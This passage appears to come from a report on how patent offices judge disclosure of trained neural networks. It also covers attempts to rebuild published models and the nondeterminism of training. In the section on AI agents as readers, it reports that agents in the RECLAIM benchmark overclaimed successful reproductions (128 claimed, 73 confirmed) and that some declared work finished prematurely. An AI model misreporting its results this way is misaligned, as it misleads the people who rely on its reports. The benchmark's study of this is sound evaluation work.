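The system in Example 20 generates a numerical representation of a face. A first network divides the picture into regions, such as the eyes and the mouth, and passes each region to a separate second network. The second networks share the first network's results, which reduces the memory needed. To make the regions more accurate, the applicant adds a spatial transformer, a known component that learns to select the relevant part of a picture. The description does not specify where in the first network this component goes, and states that the position is not limited.

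CNIPA accepts the application because a skilled person knows that the component works as a unit and can still find regions whether it is in the first layer or a middle one. Both kinds of network are well known, and the description makes clear what each layer passes to the next. An applicant may therefore omit an architectural detail that does not affect the result.

Example 21 fails. It predicts cancer from a routine blood count, a blood chemistry test and a photograph of the face, and promises better accuracy than tumour markers, the substances in blood that doctors use as signs of cancer. CNIPA gives three reasons for refusing it:

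- The two blood tests contain dozens of measurements each, and the description does not identify which ones matter or how to weight them.
- Apart from a few cancers such as skin cancer of the face, science has not established that facial features are related to cancer, and the description offers no evidence.
- The applicant provides no validation data to show that the method beats tumour markers, or even does clearly better than chance.

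The objection about blood measurements is the least convincing. An engineer could use all of them as inputs and find the useful ones through training, much as the owner of the European steel patent proposed. Here, the list of available measurements is at least complete. The lack of validation data is more serious because a reader cannot tell whether the effort would succeed without such data.

This example is the closest the guidelines come to a refusal for missing training data. The claim describes the training set only as a "large-scale" sample of people, with blood results and a photograph for each, but CNIPA does not cite that vagueness as a reason. In neither example does CNIPA penalise the applicant for keeping the dataset private.

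The validation data must also match the promise in the description. The heart detector's 95% accuracy is clearly better than guessing. If the company also promised greater accuracy than existing detectors, it would need to compare its detector with them.

The 2026 revision of China's patent examination guidelines changes disclosure rules less than EPO's *China Patent Examination Guidelines 2026*, a page for European applicants, suggests when it describes the revision as a significant evolution of the Chinese system. Since 2020 the guidelines had required applicants to explain how an algorithm works together with an invention's technical features and what advantages result. The revision's more detailed list largely follows trial guidance from December 2024, CNIPA's *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）* (2024), which distinguishes inventions by their contribution. Applicants who improve training should describe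 the algorithm and procedure, and those who design a new model should describe its structure and, where necessary, report experiments. Those who apply a model should explain the connection between input and output if it is not apparent.

CNIPA's *关于《人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）》的说明* (2024), a note accompanying the trial guidance, presents the guidance as an interpretation of existing rules to help applicants. The 2026 amendments are final and carry more weight. CNIPA acknowledges in the guidance that the same model and settings may not produce the expected effect, so it is somewhat surprising that neither the guidance nor the amendments require applicants to report repeated training runs.

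The 2026 amendments also bar patents on inventions whose data collection breaks the law. CNIPA's example is a system that recognises shoppers' faces to work out which mattresses they like. CNIPA objects partly because the application does not show that the data was collected lawfully. A company that describes its 200,000 heart recordings should therefore mention the patients' consent or another legal basis.

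In China, the invention must also involve an inventive step. Training a known fruit-counting method on pictures of ships is not inventive if nothing about the model or its training changes. A network that grades scrap steel is inventive because the applicant adapted its layers to pick out the edges and textures of overlapping pieces, and the claim specifies how many paths of layers do each job. Describing the architecture in detail can therefore help a Chinese application on inventive step as well as disclosure. If the heart detector uses an existing architecture and training method, it may not be inventive, even if the specification is complete.

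### Korea: four conditions and a generous exception

The Korean Intellectual Property Office became the Ministry of Intellectual Property in October 2025, according to GJE's *UKIPO update*, a patent firm's bulletin. The office's completed guide for AI inventions dates from December 2020, and the office still relied on it in the answers that the EPO collected, last updated in June 2024.

Like Japan, Korea requires a correlation between a trained model's input and output. WIPO sets out the four conditions under which the Korean office considers the correlation specifically described:

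1. The applicant specifies the training data.
2. The characteristics of those data are related in a way that helps solve the technical problem.
3. The applicant specifically describes the model or the training process.
4. Training with those data or that process produces a model that solves the problem.

The heart detector could meet all four. The company specifies its labelled recordings, explains that irregular intervals and the missing wave distinguish the two groups, describes the architecture and recipe, and reports the 95% test result.

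In Korea, an applicant who misses a condition can still succeed if a skilled person would understand the correlation from an example in the description. For ordinary machine learning, an applicant can also satisfy the requirement by describing only a general training process, if that process can solve the problem and the applicant has verified the effect. Good test results can therefore make up for a thin account of the training. This is sensible for a routine classifier, since a reader who knows that ordinary training worked has a good reason to try it.

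Korean examiners expect more detail when the invention lies in preparing the data. If the company's invention were a way of cleaning noisy smartwatch recordings before training, it would have to explain how the cleaning works and how the cleaned data relate to the raw data. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the applicant must describe the program's possible actions, its environment and the rewards.

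The worked examples in the guide are fairly strict. The Korean answers to the EPO list nine examples on enablement, from the chapters on AI, robots and self-driving vehicles, and only two pass. The AI example fails because its description names the training data but not the correlation between input and output, which a skilled person could not presume. The claim also lacks support for the same reason.

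### India and Brazil: general rules

Section 10(4) of India's Patents Act, which applies to every field, requires the applicant to "fully and particularly" describe the invention, its operation or use, and the method of performing it. The applicant must also disclose the best method it knows of performing the invention. The patent office's guidelines help examiners apply the Act, but the Act prevails if the two conflict. WIPO's study has no separate section on India.

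The best-method rule is stronger in India than in the United States because an Indian court can revoke a patent for breaking it. If the heart company had tried twenty training recipes, it could not safely disclose a worse one and keep the best one secret. A challenger might argue that the best way to perform the invention is to load the weights the company already has. That argument would be stronger against a claim to a detector than against a claim to a training method. The claim to the weights may also be ineligible, because the Act excludes algorithms and computer programs "per se".

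Brazil's patent office issued its guidelines on computer-implemented inventions by ordinance in 2020. According to WIPO, they allow applicants to include short excerpts of source code that help a reader understand and reproduce the invention. WIPO's study includes no worked example from Brazil of disclosing a trained model.

In its 2022 answers to WIPO, Brazil, like Mexico, identified the correlation between input and output as an essential point. It also raised concerns about imprecise terms, including the names of a model's parameters and hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training). In a Brazilian application, the heart company should therefore state the actual number of layers and step size rather than refer to "an optimised deep network".

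### Differences in substance and in wording

Much of the difference between the offices is in vocabulary. Japan and Korea require a correlation between input and output, China requires a relationship between them, and the EPO requires a technical effect that is credible across the claim. In practice, examiners at all four offices ask whether a reader has good reason to expect that training on the given inputs will work. The vegetable and cancer applications would probably fail at any of them.

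None of the offices generally requires applicants to hand over the training dataset. Germany told WIPO that small changes in the data may change a network's results, but that readers can usually obtain an invention's essential benefits without the same data. Portugal wanted applicants to identify suitable input data, or at least one suitable dataset, much as the EPO board did in the aortic pressure case. Türkiye went furthest, saying that an explanation of the trained weights is useful and that it expected inventions to mostly fail if their designers cannot understand how they reach a prediction. Germany saw little difficulty with such inventions if the applicant gives enough detail about the algorithm and its training. These were statements of national practice to WIPO, not court rulings.

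Some differences could change the outcome of an application. The European board rejected the steel patent partly because it did not specify which measurements to use. A Japanese examiner might have been more receptive, since it is common knowledge that heat and melt chemistry wear down a furnace lining. But the owner would still have had to give usable instructions, and under the JPO's handbook a block diagram or flow chart may not be enough.

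Japan told WIPO that its support requirement means the same thing as the US written description requirement. But Microsoft's event-recommendation software, which failed the US requirement, might well have passed in Japan, because the reasoning of Case 47 would let a reader presume that facts about users and events affect which events interest those users.

The offices also treat test results differently. In Korea, good results can make up for a general description of training, and in China, the lack of such results counted against the cancer application. In the United States, a lack of working examples does not by itself make a disclosure inadequate.

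The table compares what each office expects applicants to disclose for an invention built on a trained network. The entries for India reflect only the Patents Act, and those for Brazil reflect the position in 2022.

| Office | Architecture | Training data | Training recipe | Weights | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | A known type may be enough | Kind of data, with a presumable or proven link to the output | A known method may be enough | No general demand; a bare parameter set is ineligible | Needed if nothing else establishes the link |
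| China | Necessary modules, layers or connections | Choice of inputs and outputs, and their relationship | Necessary steps and parameters | No general demand | Needed if the promised effect is otherwise doubtful |
| Korea | Model or training process, described specifically | Specified, with a link to the output; preparation too if it is the main feature | A general account is enough if the effect is verified | No general demand | Can make up for a general account of training |
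| India | Enough to perform the invention | Enough to perform the invention | Best method known to the applicant | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Brazil | Precise technical terms | Link between input and output | Precise terms for parameters and settings | No stated demand | No stated demand |
| United States | Known models may be named; new ones need detail | Described where the result depends on them | Steps that show how the inventor reaches the result | No general demand | Helpful, but their absence alone does not defeat enablement |
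| EPO | Enough to carry out the invention across the claim | Characteristics that the effect depends on, not usually the dataset | Enough to repeat the training without undue burden | No general demand | One way to make the effect credible, besides explanation or proof |

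## Rebuilding a network from its published architecture, data and training recipe

Judges and examiners usually don't see anyone try to build an invention before they decide whether a skilled person could. Machine-learning researchers have tried to rebuild networks, often because they wanted to use or check one whose developers had published a description but withheld some of what was needed to build it. Their attempts show how much work each missing item leaves to the reader. The researchers mostly worked from scientific papers, whose writers had no legal duty to enable anyone to rebuild the network, and they usually counted a rebuild as successful if its average test score came close to the original's.

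### Missing settings in a breast-screening system

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) describes a Google system for detecting breast cancer in mammograms. The system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points on American data and 1.2 points on British data. The paper explains the method in words, but the team withheld the code and the weights.

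*Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) lists the details a reader would still need to retrain the system, which combined three networks. For one network, the original paper omitted the step size, its schedule, the number of passes through the data and the momentum (how much of each update carries over into the next). For another, it did not name the optimiser. It also left out the settings for augmentation, the random alteration of training images that helps a network cope with variety. The critics concluded that nobody outside Google could reproduce the training.

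In their reply, McKinney and colleagues acknowledged the omissions and supplied the settings in an addendum, but they still declined to release the code. They wrote that most of their work built on open-source software that Google had already published, and that much of the remaining code only moved data around the company's own computers. Any researcher could apply for the British images, and another group had already published results with them. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google could not share them.

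Neither side reported trying to rebuild the system, so they were disagreeing about a prediction. Under *Wands*, the missing settings look like a modest gap. An engineer who tries five step sizes for each of two networks needs ten training runs, or 25 if the best choice for one network depends on the other. But if each network also has three possible schedules, the 25 runs become 225. A few lines of text would have made these runs unnecessary, and a patent applicant could not have added those lines in an addendum after filing.

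### CLIP and a substitute for private data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match pictures with captions. It can sort new pictures into categories by choosing the caption that fits best. OpenAI published the architecture, the main settings and the weights of several versions, but not the 400 million pairs of pictures and captions used to train them.

Researchers on the open-source project OpenCLIP wrote their own training software, and the non-profit group LAION collected a public dataset from the web that was the same size as OpenAI's. Training one of the smaller rebuilt networks took about 4,600 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, which would cost roughly $9,000 at $2 an hour. The network classified 62.96% of a standard set of photographs correctly, compared with 63.2% for OpenAI's version.

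The resemblance was weaker in other respects. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports training a series of these networks on up to two billion public pairs. Although the architectures were identical to OpenAI's and the recipes similar, the two families improved at different rates as they grew, a difference the paper attributes to the training data. OpenAI's networks gained more at classifying pictures, while the public ones gained more at finding the picture that matches a caption. A reader of OpenAI's paper could therefore have built a network that met a claim to a stated score on the photograph test, but could not have counted on matching CLIP on every other task.

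LAION could replace the missing data with little labelling work because web pictures already have captions, but heart recordings need a cardiologist to label them. At one minute each, labelling 200,000 recordings would take over 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, even if the reader already had the recordings. In *White*, the machine-tool case, the Federal Circuit found a similar amount of programming clearly unreasonable.

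### AlphaFold and the cost of preparing data

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind described the network and its training in a long supplement and released the weights. However, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind did not release the training code or the prepared training data.

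The known protein structures were public, but the network also needs an alignment for each protein, which is a table that lines up the protein's sequence with those of related proteins. According to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, preparing the alignments for large-scale training takes millions of hours of processor time. The OpenFold project did this work and published a dataset of about five million alignments.

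*OpenProteinSet* describes how its team rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, which they trained on 44 GPUs. The team compared the two networks on 90 protein segments from a prediction contest, scoring how closely each predicted shape matched the measured one on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the segments.

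But the team used more than the published description. In an intermediate stage of DeepMind's recipe, a partly trained network predicts the shapes of proteins whose structures nobody has measured, and those predictions become further training data. Training a network for this stage from scratch would have cost too much, so the team used DeepMind's weights to predict the shapes of 270,000 proteins. It also trained on structures measured up to December 2021, including some measured after DeepMind's paper came out. The experiment shows that the description was essentially complete, but the experiment understates what a reader without the weights would have had to spend.

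AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA, was a harder test. When Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in May 2024, they gave detailed pseudocode but neither code nor weights, and outsiders could use the network only through a website. After protests from scientists, the companies released the code in November and offered the weights to academics on request. By then the start-up Chai Discovery had built a similar network. Chai reported a 77% success rate on a benchmark of placing drug-like molecules in proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3.

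A group at MIT released another rebuild of AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, in the same month as the official code. It trained partly on the 270,000 predicted shapes from the OpenFold project, so the earlier rebuild made the later one easier. ByteDance, which also rebuilt AlphaFold 3, reported that it had to resolve ambiguous steps and correct typos in the published description. Because these specialists finished within months, a court would probably find that the pseudocode enables readers with their knowledge and computers to rebuild the model, but it might hesitate to treat such teams as having ordinary skill.

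### DeepSeek-R1 and the details of training

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company published the weights and a paper on the training method, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and earns a reward for correct ones. It did not publish the problems or the training code.

Parts of the result were easy to reproduce. Within days, a group at Berkeley applied the method to a small model, for less than $30 by its own account, and taught it to check and revise its answers in an arithmetic game. Reaching DeepSeek's scores was harder. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a model with 32 billion weights and scored 30% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. The researchers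 then made five changes, including to how the algorithm treats overlong answers and which problems it uses for each update, and reached 50%.

They had chosen their own training problems, so the data may explain part of the original shortfall. Still, they closed the gap by changing the algorithm and how it handled samples, without a new architecture. An engineer who followed DeepSeek's text literally would have obtained a model that improved with training but performed much worse than the one DeepSeek described. That might be enough for a claim to the training method. If the claim required a score of at least 45%, the engineer would have had to find the missing changes by research.

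### Which missing item costs most

Architecture was the smallest obstacle in all these cases, because the developers either described it or used a known type. Missing settings are easy to disclose but can be expensive to find, depending on the price of a training run. The heart detector is small, with 5 million weights, so an engineer could tune it over dozens of training runs, but nobody could tune AlphaFold 2 that way on 44 GPUs.

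Data processing was the largest expense for AlphaFold 2, even though the underlying protein structures were public. Private training data can be a bigger obstacle if, unlike CLIP's, they have no public substitute.

A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its language model OLMo in 2024 with the weights, training data, training code, logs and intermediate versions saved during training. It did the same for later generations, including Olmo 3 in November 2025. Anyone rebuilding these models still needs the computers, but does not have to guess settings or find substitute data. No patent office requires this much disclosure, so the releases are more useful as a benchmark than as a legal standard. If an engineer cannot get a similar network even from a complete release, the problem is the procedure or the engineer, not the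 disclosure.

### AI agents as readers

An AI agent is a language model that can write programs, run them and act on the results with little supervision. Agents now attempt the kind of rebuilding that the OpenFold team did by hand, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers to replicate from a leading machine-learning conference held in 2024. The agents had to write all the code themselves without seeing the original code. The evaluators then ran each submission on a fresh computer, so that an agent could not simply type in the expected results. A second language model graded the submissions against a total of 8,316 requirements, which one author of each paper had helped to write.

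The score is a weighted average. Suppose the list for the heart detector gave a weight of 1 to a correct architecture, 1 to a completed training run and 2 to an accuracy close to 95%. An agent that met the first two criteria but reached only 80% accuracy would score 2 out of 4, or 50%. Its network would still fall outside a claim to networks with at least 95% accuracy.

The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. Most models stopped early, either declaring the work finished or giving up. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when the researchers prevented it from stopping. They also recruited eight people who held or were pursuing a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1.

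The papers may still have enabled their readers despite the 41% score, because 48 hours is a short time for work that patent law might allow to take months. The test was also generous in one way, since a patent's reader cannot ask the inventor for help. Each paper came with an addendum of clarifications from its authors, because the text alone left too much open.

A year later, scores were higher and attempts cost less. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, built a system of several agents that record plans, results and failures in shared files, so that one can continue where another stopped. It averaged 33.73% on the same 20 papers at about $12 a paper, while GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's own coding tool, averaged 29.45% at about $33. Starace and colleagues had estimated $400 for a 12-hour attempt with o1. The comparison is rough because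 the two studies used different graders and time limits. The system's scores on single papers ranged from 8% to 61%, so some papers were much easier to reproduce from their text than others. Grading cost about another $42 a paper.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, come closest to measuring what each missing item costs. They chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference and picked one result from each in advance. They then sorted the papers by what the authors had released:

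| Released by the authors | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data, no code | 33 | 15% |

The drop from 41% to 27% is small enough to be chance. The agent that led the first two groups scored only 12% in the third, a fall that is unlikely to be chance. Results are worse without the code because it contains settings and data handling that authors leave out of their prose. For seven papers, however, a released model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper, so a reader would have had to work out which one produced the reported result.

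The agents caused many of the failures themselves. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget, and in 63 of 400 attempts the agent implemented the method but never checked any part against the paper's figures. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so a well-equipped engineer could probably do better in late 2026. Another 76 attempts followed the method faithfully but missed the target number, and some of these misses may just reflect normal variation between runs of the same recipe.

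How closely a rebuilt network must match the original is partly a choice. *RECLAIM* sets a tolerance for each result. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of details that papers leave unstated, uses a relative gap, which is the difference between the official and rebuilt scores divided by the larger of the two. A heart detector that reaches 90% accuracy instead of 95% has a gap of 5/95, or about 5%. Although this gap is small, the rebuilt network makes twice as many errors and falls outside a claim that requires 95% accuracy.

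Without code, human researchers have done better than the agents in *RECLAIM*. One long-running effort, which Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%. The researcher behind it allowed much more time and judged success differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* argues for testing papers this way because, if nobody can reproduce a result without the authors' code, the paper may have failed to capture what made the method work. Patent disclosure is easier in this respect, because a specification can include the code, and a program that runs enables its reader whether or not the prose would have been enough.

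### The argument that cheap experiments allow a shorter disclosure

The court in *Wands* accepted extensive screening because laboratories did it routinely. If an agent can try a hundred settings overnight, an engineer needs little effort to find those a specification omits, and a text that was inadequate in 2020 might be adequate now. In *RECLAIM*, a reproduction attempt cost $12.21 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66 including failed attempts.

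Biotechnology lawyers have made a similar argument. IPWatchdog's *Is AI the Answer for Meeting Patent Enablement Requirements?* (2025) reports a growing view that tools such as AlphaFold 3 could support broad antibody claims, because a patent's reader could use a computer to predict working variants from one known sequence. Its author asks whether judges would still regard such screening, however fast, as the trial and error that made Amgen's claims invalid. The author advises running the predictions before filing and listing the successful candidates in the application. This is safer because the applicant then does the searching. One reader of the article warned that a challenger could later find listed examples that do not work.

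The argument holds best for ordinary settings in a small neural network. It is much weaker when each trial requires an expensive training run, because agents save the engineer time but don't reduce the computing needed. In *RECLAIM*, GPU time made up 78% of the total cost even though the researchers capped every experiment at 96 GPU-hours.

An agent also cannot collect private heart recordings. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers whose data an outsider could not freely obtain, so their study did not test the effect of missing data, which would be the heart company's biggest problem.

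The reader must also be able to tell whether the rebuilt network works. Agents in *RECLAIM* reported 128 successful reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. One model claimed 43 successes and had 10. An engineer rebuilding the heart detector can catch a false success by running the network on the 10,000 test recordings, if the company has released them. If the applicant provides no test, the reader has only the agent's report to rely on.

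In a 2026 event lasting 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for those agents, explains that many papers come without code or are hard to reproduce. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but all the claims in only 266, or 12%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

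*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to direct a larger coding agent. Its training tasks were to recreate charts that the researchers had blacked out of published papers. On 68 test tasks from scientific fields absent from its training, Faraday scored on average 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone.

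Falck and colleagues describe replication as exploration guided by hypotheses, much like open-ended research, because a paper omits so much of the work behind it. That description would help a patent challenger, since European boards reject a disclosure that amounts to an invitation to a research programme. An agent that completes the programme quickly has still had to do research.

### The filing date and ordinary skill

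Even where the argument succeeds, it applies only to patents filed after the tools became available, because a disclosure must be adequate at filing. Amgen's expert testified that nobody could reliably work out an antibody's structure from its sequence. AlphaFold 3 came close to doing that within a year of the Supreme Court's ruling, but it could not have helped Amgen, whose patents issued in 2014.

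For neural networks, a difference of months in the filing date could matter. If the heart company filed in April 2025, a reader's AI agent would have resembled the one that scored 21% on *PaperBench*. A reader of an identical application filed a year later would have had a more capable agent.

Proving this in court could be difficult. If somebody challenges the heart patent in 2031, the company's expert would need an agent from the time of filing, which the developer may have withdrawn. Agents built on published weights are easier to preserve, and three of the four that Salunkhe and colleagues tested used such weights. The expert would also have to make sure that the agent had not learned about the invention after filing. Models in *RECLAIM* were newer than the papers and may have seen the papers' original code during training, so a successful rebuild could reflect memory rather than skill.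 A model whose training data ended before the filing date avoids that problem.

The tool must also be ordinary. Faraday was a research prototype in August 2026, and few engineers would have had anything like it. General coding agents are more widely available, and two readers who argued at length in the comments on IPWatchdog agreed that ordinary skill covers the use of ordinary tools, including AI tools. The same caution applies to people. The human participants in *PaperBench* came from strong universities, passed a technical test and chose the papers they felt most confident about, so a typical engineer might well have done worse. A disclosure that only such people can follow may not satisfy the law.

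One of those two readers thought that relying on AI tools carries the same risk of obviousness as relying on the reader's own knowledge. The other replied that a chatbot is not a prior publication, and that an examiner must still give a reason for combining earlier work. The second is right about the procedure, but an examiner could still argue that the skilled person's AI agent would have filled the gaps in an earlier paper.

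The heart company could test both points before it files by giving one agent the draft specification and the data a reader would have, and a second agent only the earlier literature and the goal of detecting atrial fibrillation at 95% accuracy. If the first agent succeeds and the second fails over repeated attempts, the company has evidence that its text teaches something and that the network was not obvious. If both fail, the company still has time to add the missing settings or code. If both succeed, the text is probably enabling, but the company has also learned that any competent engineer could have built the detector without it.

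## Why the same training recipe can give different networks

The teams that rebuilt CLIP and AlphaFold had to fill gaps in what the developers had published. Suppose the heart company leaves no gaps. It releases the architecture, the 200,000 labelled recordings, the training code, every setting and the seed, and an engineer runs the code on another machine. Whether the engineer has reproduced the company's network depends on the sense of the word:

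- Same weights: all 5 million numbers are identical.
- Same performance: the two networks have equal average scores on a test, such as 95% on the 10,000 test recordings.
- Same behaviour: the two networks give the same output for every input, including kinds of recording that the training data did not contain.

Networks with the same weights behave alike, apart from small rounding effects, and therefore get similar scores. But networks that behave alike can have different weights, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its behaviour. Two networks can also both score 95% but behave differently, misclassifying different patients.

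### Seeds, rounding and hardware

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separately measures the seed's two main effects, on the starting weights and on the data order, in language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the final loss (the average penalty) was 0.0082 across five runs that differed in both, 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Two independent sources of variation of those sizes would have combined to about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with only five runs per group, but either source alone seems to produce nearly the full spread. Earlier experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) offer an explanation, that training is extremely sensitive to small changes, whatever their origin.

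Some small differences remain even when the engineer uses the company's seed, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, so usually only the last ones change.

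Training a network involves an enormous number of such sums. A GPU divides each sum among many small processing units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the chip, the software and the number of GPUs. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split one language model across four GPUs instead of two, and some of its next-word predictions changed before any training. When they stored numbers in a 4-bit format, which makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the usual 16-bit format.

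*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how different makes of chip add further discrepancies. Some hardware multiplies and adds in a single step and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own random number generator. A company that wants others to start from the same point should therefore publish the starting weights and the data order as files, or specify the generator.

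A difference in the last digit can grow, because each update of the heart detector's weights affects the next, and there are 100,000 updates. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Changes early in training reliably caused the runs to diverge, but the effect shrank quickly for changes made later. The researchers also compared the networks after matching up their units, to allow for reordering, and concluded that the runs were heading for distinct solutions.

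Reusing the seed without controlling the arithmetic does little to make two networks match. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which requests to refuse. The correlation was 0.985 for models built on the same training run, 0.844 for repeat runs with the same seed, and 0.814 for runs with different seeds.

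### What exact repetition costs

Fixing the seed takes almost no effort. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, treats fixing the seed and getting identical bits as separate goals. On a single machine, an engineer can often get identical bits by switching on the software's deterministic mode. Getting them on a different machine is much harder, and researchers have only recently managed it for large networks.

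Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can check the training bit for bit. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds at the same points on every machine. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and it feeds in the training text in an order that does not depend on how many GPUs it uses. They published a digital fingerprint of the network's state after each of the roughly 81,000 training steps. An auditor can repeat any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare fingerprints. Repeating every step on one machine would take too long, so the team plans for many auditors to share the work.

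Standard software trained the same architecture 6.8 times as fast as the team's method on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times as fast on six such machines. Because of this slower training, the team used only a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for its OLMo 2 model of similar size, and their model scores lower on benchmarks.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method for the 4-bit format that needs less computation. If a computer adds without rounding, it gets the same answer in any order. They noticed that ordinary GPU arithmetic already has enough digits to do this for more than 99% of the results in a typical run, so their software checks for the exceptions and recomputes those exactly. A model with 8 billion weights trained identically on AMD and NVIDIA chips, but only for 200 steps, a tiny part of a normal training run. On the larger inputs they tested, each step took 12%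 to 60% longer than in the same format without a guarantee of identical results.

The heart detector is small enough that the company could easily use these methods. If training normally takes two hours, a sevenfold slowdown would extend it to fourteen. The software could be a bigger problem than the extra time. Donaghy and colleagues describe their library of reproducible operations as proprietary, so a patent that relied on it could fail for the same reason White's machine-tool patent did, unless readers could obtain the library or write a substitute.

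Rounding also affects a finished network. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a language model with fixed weights can give different answers on different types of GPU, or when the computer processes a different number of requests together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab addressed the second cause in 2025. The company's method produced 1,000 identical answers to one request, but it makes a model take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long to answer, according to Rhyner and colleagues. Another team later reduced the extra time to about 34%.

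A language model is especially sensitive to rounding because each word it produces influences the next, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer. The heart detector produces a single number, and if rounding moves that number from 0.73142 to 0.73143, the diagnosis stays the same. Rounding could change the diagnosis only for a recording whose output is almost exactly at the cut-off.

### How often two equally accurate networks disagree

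Since most engineers will not repeat the training exactly, the more practical question is how much their networks will differ from the company's. Consider two yes-or-no detectors that are each 95% accurate and that process the same 100,000 recordings. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

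so they disagree on 9,500 recordings. On another 250 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%) both are wrong and therefore agree.

The errors need not be independent. Each detector makes 5,000 errors, so the number of disagreements is 10,000 minus twice the number of errors they share. Disagreements can therefore range from none, if the detectors make exactly the same errors, to 10,000 recordings, or 10%, if they share none. Both detectors score 95% in every case, so the engineer cannot tell from the score alone how often they disagree.

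In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a standard test, and any two disagreed on 6.9% of the answers on average. With three possible answers, independent errors at that accuracy would have produced about 28% disagreement. The copies evidently shared most of their mistakes, and all 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 test examples.

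The copies differed much more on sentences designed to detect a particular shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words occur will answer that it does. The copies' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would have given 50%. The standard test contained too few such pairs to reveal the difference.

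D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on data from the same source as the training data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but pairs of them disagreed on 16.0% of the pictures. On a test set of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings, pairs disagreed on 50.9%.

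The copies' scores also varied about 20 times as much on heavily pixelated pictures as on clean ones. A copy's score on clean pictures did not predict its score on pixelated ones, so an engineer who trains several networks and keeps the one that scores best on clean data may still choose one that performs badly on poor recordings.

The image classifiers disagreed less than half as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the copies of BERT about a quarter as often. By that very rough guide, two heart detectors would disagree on between 2,000 and 4,000 of the 100,000 recordings if the recordings resembled the training data. The number could be higher for smartwatch recordings. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina and that, again, differed only in their random starting values. The networks' accuracy varied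 more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. For two of the networks, the match between predicted and actual risk was nearly identical on the familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one.

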